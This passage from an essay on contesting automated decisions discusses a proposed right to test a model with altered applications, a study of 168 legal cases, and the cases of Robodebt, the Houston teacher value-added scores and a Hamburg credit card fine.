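Stewart argues that research and regulation have focused on opacity, and proposes a right to evidence to address the second failure. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. They could submit up to 50 altered applications to the same version of the model that made the decision and see the scores. In an invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71, so the employer has to justify the difference.

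Unlike with a counterfactual explanation, the person affected chooses what to test. The loan applicant could remove the missed payment and see the score rise to 60, but only if they knew it was on file, so they would need to see their data first. A dishonest company could also make the test version behave better than the real one, as in the experiments that fooled LIME and SHAP. Stewart suggests unannounced inspections and penalties to prevent this.

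Huang and Grote also want people to be able to query the model, with help from a case worker who knows which questions are worth asking. They warn that the number of queries has to be limited, because someone could otherwise reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information.

#### What 168 legal cases can show

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access to evidence, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. The quality of the explanation made hardly any difference. Challengers with access to evidence succeeded 94% of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challenges with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

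Stewart cautions that these figures don't show that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed.

The data has other weaknesses. One person classified all the cases. The number of completed cases without evidence is 11 in one table and 13 in another. Stewart's text describes three lost cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as having had evidence, but the case list records none for them. Three more of the losses were claims against Uber and Lyft that ended because of arbitration agreements, so evidence might not have helped. "Success" also includes settlements and regulators' findings, which need not reverse a decision.

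The case for a right to evidence doesn't depend on these numbers, because it is unfair to expect someone to disprove a claim about themselves that they can't inspect.

### Would a legal justification be better?

Górski wants lenders to justify refusals much as judges justify rulings, and argues that technical explanations are written for developers. Górski calls these explanations a "regulatory fiction" when they are all a consumer gets. The 2022 paper on adversarial contexts reports broad consensus that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable, but the paper predates the main court rulings on credit scores.

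Some courts have accepted much less. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the overall weights its system gave to different factors, not how they affected the individual. Górski's criticism of this is convincing, because the loan applicant might then learn that payment history is important in general, but not that the lender believed they had missed a payment.

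But a legal justification can also rest on a false fact. The lender could write, "Our policy excludes applicants with heavy debts and a recent missed payment, and you have both." The argument is valid, but the applicant did not miss a payment. They can contest the decision because the letter names the missed payment. A letter saying only that their credit history did not meet the lender's policy would sound just as legal but be much less useful. A justification therefore needs to state the specific facts and where they came from.

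Explanations also serve several legal purposes. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) examined European and some German law, including data protection, product safety, liability and the duties of people who manage a company on others' behalf. They derived requirements for explanation methods from each area and concluded that existing methods don't fully meet them, particularly because it is hard to tell whether an explanation is correct and how certain it is. For example, a manager who must show that it was prudent to rely on a credit model needs evidence about thousands of loans, while a refused applicant needs the facts of their own case.

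### The case for explanations

The best reply to the critics is that people have to know where to look before they can collect evidence. *Enabling contestation*, a paper on AI in courts, treats the right to an explanation as a substantive requirement that safeguards people's ability to contest decisions. In the loan example, a sentence about a payment missed on 10 November 2025 would be enough. The applicant would know the missed payment wasn't theirs and could ask the credit agency to correct the record, without submitting 50 altered applications.

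The critics accept much of this. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that a suspicious explanation can be a starting point, and the right counterfactual helps Aisha find the error in her mortgage application. The reply works best when a decision depends on facts people know about themselves, such as their income or whether they paid a bill. It works less well when only the organisation can calculate the disputed figure, or when the organisation ignores people who point out a mistake, and both problems have occurred on a large scale.

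### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data usually covered much longer periods. When people didn't supply more detailed figures, the system divided their total income evenly between the fortnights.

Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was 26,000 dollars, or an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The system would apply that average to every fortnight on benefits, when they had actually earned nothing, and would calculate a debt.

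The debts were hard to challenge even though this calculation was simple. The first letters told people that the tax office's figures differed from what they had reported, and asked them to check their income online. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the letters were unclear and omitted the helpline's phone number. Many people didn't realise that the government would average their income if they didn't enter the details. They often had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove a debt that the government had not properly established.

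Those payslips could expose the error in a single case, but a decision record that gave the source of each fortnight's income as "annual total divided by 26" would have exposed it in all of them. The government also had internal legal advice from 2014 that income averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, according to the 2023 report of the royal commission that investigated the scheme.

Some people got their debts overturned. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a more prominent ruling, but the department didn't appeal and continued to use the method. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, so other people could not easily rely on them.

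Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it had no proper basis for claiming it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone the same month, and in 2020 it promised to refund about 721 million Australian dollars. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation.

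A better letter would have helped many people challenge their own debts. But after losing a case, the department also needed to check whether it had made the same mistake in other people's cases.

### The Houston teachers

The school district in Houston, Texas, evaluated teachers partly by value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher's pupils have improved compared with what their earlier results would predict. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS and kept the code and other details secret.

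Teachers received their scores and general information about the method, but not enough to repeat the calculation. The United States has no general right to an explanation (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), so the teachers and their union relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before a public employer takes away a protected job.

In May 2017 a federal court rejected several of the teachers' claims but allowed their claim about fair procedure to go to trial. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information they had. The teachers' expert had seen much more of the code than any teacher could, and still could not reproduce the scores.

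Even a teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction. The district had told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and that this could alter everyone else's scores.

A record of one teacher's case would therefore not have been enough to check a score. An independent expert would have needed the test results for the whole district, the lists that matched pupils to teachers, and the exact version of the software. Teachers could have done part of the checking themselves. A teacher who saw the list of pupils behind their score might have noticed a child they had never taught. A plain-language statement that their pupils had improved less than expected would not have revealed that mistake.

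The case ended with a settlement in October 2017. The court had not decided whether any score was wrong, and the teachers had never been able to check the scores. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

### Credit card refusals in Hamburg

A more recent case is closer to the invented loan. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced that it had fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company's software had rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit ratings. When the customers asked why, the company did not give them adequate information.

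These customers had an obvious reason to suspect a mistake, but they could not tell whether the software had used wrong data or applied a rule they didn't know about. A decision record with the input, criteria and result would have let the company answer them. The authority set a lower fine because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures.

Stewart lists this case as a success with full access to evidence. The success was more limited for the customers, because the authority fined the company for failing to inform them, but the fine itself did not reverse the refusals.
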